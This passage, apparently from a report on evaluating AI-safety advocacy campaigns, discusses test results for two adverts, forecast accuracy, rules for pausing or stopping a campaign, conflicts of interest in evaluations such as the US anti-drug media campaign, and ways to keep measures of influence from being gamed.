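| Put extinction above 20% | +6 points | +2 points |
| Think nothing will matter | +5 points | No change |
| Want AI banned from hospitals | +4 points | +1 point |
| Viewers who identified the main claim | 41% | 68% |

The one-point difference in support for the law is well within the margin of error, so "Countdown" has no clear advantage. It does make people feel more hopeless and more favourable to a policy that would give up medical benefits without making powerful models safer. In the media log, 30 of the 50 articles about "Countdown" misstated its claim. A paid critic then notices that the advert presents the mean answer in a survey as the typical researcher's view, and the coalition publishes a correction.

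In January, the coalition also forecast a 70% chance that the law would pass that year, an 80% chance of recruiting 20,000 members, and a 60% chance that support would rise by at least three points. Only the rise in support happened. The coalition's average Brier score is 0.43, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by saying 50% every time. Three forecasts are too few to prove overconfidence, but the coalition should be more cautious about next year's plans.

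The coalition decides to **redirect**. It withdraws "Countdown", keeps "Break-in", and brings the next survey forward to June because hopelessness, at 28%, is close to the limit. If neither advert had done harm and hopelessness had stayed at 18%, it would have **continued** with both. If hopelessness reaches 31% in the June survey, the coalition must **stop** using "Break-in" too, since that advert also seems to raise estimates of extinction risk slightly. It would have to stop even if support for the law were still below 70%, and pursue the law by other means, such as meeting legislators.

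### Who would act on a bad result

When the people who run a campaign also pay for its evaluation, the evaluation is less trustworthy. *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies* (Wolf, Morrison and colleagues, 2020) compared evaluations of the same educational programmes. Studies that developers conducted or funded found effects 1.7 times as large as independent studies did. Wolf and colleagues also found some evidence that developers were more likely to bury disappointing results. They recommend preregistration, in which researchers publish their plans before collecting data.

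Preregistration makes a missing result easier to notice, but someone still has to look for it. Hewitt and colleagues went further by analysing every experiment in the archive, so campaigns couldn't choose which results to include. Several of the researchers worked for the company that ran the tests, which is a reason for caution, but including every experiment limits how much that could distort the findings. AI safety groups could agree to put all their message tests, including the failures, in a shared archive.

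The US government's campaign against teenage drug use shows how independent evaluation can work and how a sponsor can resist it. Congress gave the campaign more than $1.2 billion between 1998 and 2004. The White House drug policy office and its partner agency paid the research company Westat $42.7 million, about 3.5% of that sum, to evaluate it. GAO's *ONDCP Media Campaign* (2006), a review by Congress's auditors, agreed that the evaluation had found no evidence of reduced drug use. In some groups, including girls, greater exposure to the campaign was associated with higher rates of starting to use drugs, according to a passage from the review quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *No Significant Effects from Exposure to Federal Antidrug Media Campaign*.

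In Youth Today's *Uh-Oh*, an official at the auditors said the office had not been giving Congress the disappointing interim results and had begun citing other surveys in which teenage drug use was falling. The office's spokesman replied that use had fallen only in the age group the adverts targeted, and that advertising needed a different kind of evaluation. He may have been right about the method, but the office had changed its measure of success after seeing the results. Congress later provided $60 million of the $130 million requested for 2008, and Senate staff said the auditors' report was one reason it gave less than requested.

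No one has the authority to order the whole AI safety movement to stop. Even PauseAI and PauseAI US are separate organisations with different leaders. Funders could exert some control by making grants depend on published stopping levels and independent surveys. But they would have little power over groups that rely on volunteers or small donations, and funders who believe in a campaign may not want to hear that it has failed.

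Funding can also lead a group to pursue a measure for its own sake. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* recommends judging AI governance work by "minds moved", and its author declares a personal stake in the question. A group whose income depended on that measure would gain even if it moved minds too far or in the wrong direction. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend vivid stories of present harms, such as a teenager's suicide after talking to a chatbot, but acknowledge that such stories can make people think the harm is more common than it is. A group that followed their advice might score well on a measure of mobilisation while leaving its audience worse informed.

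A movement could make its measures of influence harder to game by pairing each one with another that would get worse if the campaign cheated. For example, it could count a change of opinion only if the person also understood its claims. Evaluators could also keep some questions secret until after the campaign, so that nobody could write adverts to fit them.

Campaigners may object that restraint is foolish when their rivals won't hold back. If AI companies spend millions on reassurance while safety groups withdraw their most frightening adverts, public concern could fall too low. The coalition can partly answer this by basing its stopping level on what the public believes rather than on how much the movement spends, so that it could resume if a rival campaign pushed concern back below the limit. This rule doesn't help against allies who keep using a misleading message after everyone else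 has dropped it, and the coalition could only criticise them publicly.

Campaigners may also lose less by holding back than they fear. In the first round of Engagious's tests, people supported six proposed safety measures whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. Participants in the research also found many of the claims in a rival, optimistic script hard to believe. But these were small focus groups, and some frightening messages may be much more effective than honest alternatives. If so, a movement that withdrew them would give up influence for accuracy.

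Some harm would appear too late for an annual review to detect. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* suggests that the television series *Chernobyl* may have made people too concerned about nuclear power, and such stigma could affect decisions decades later. Evaluators could contact trial participants again after a month and a year, but they would find only effects that had begun by then.

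Surveys should also continue after a campaign ends. *Changes in Youth Cigarette Use* describes how funding for Florida's anti-smoking programme fell from $78 million to $1 million by 2003. Researchers used six surveys, each of 1,800 young people, to study whether smoking rose again after the adverts stopped. A coalition that ended its campaign when concern reached a chosen level would need similar surveys to find out whether concern stayed there. It would have to set aside the money in advance, because donors rarely want to pay for a campaign that is over.
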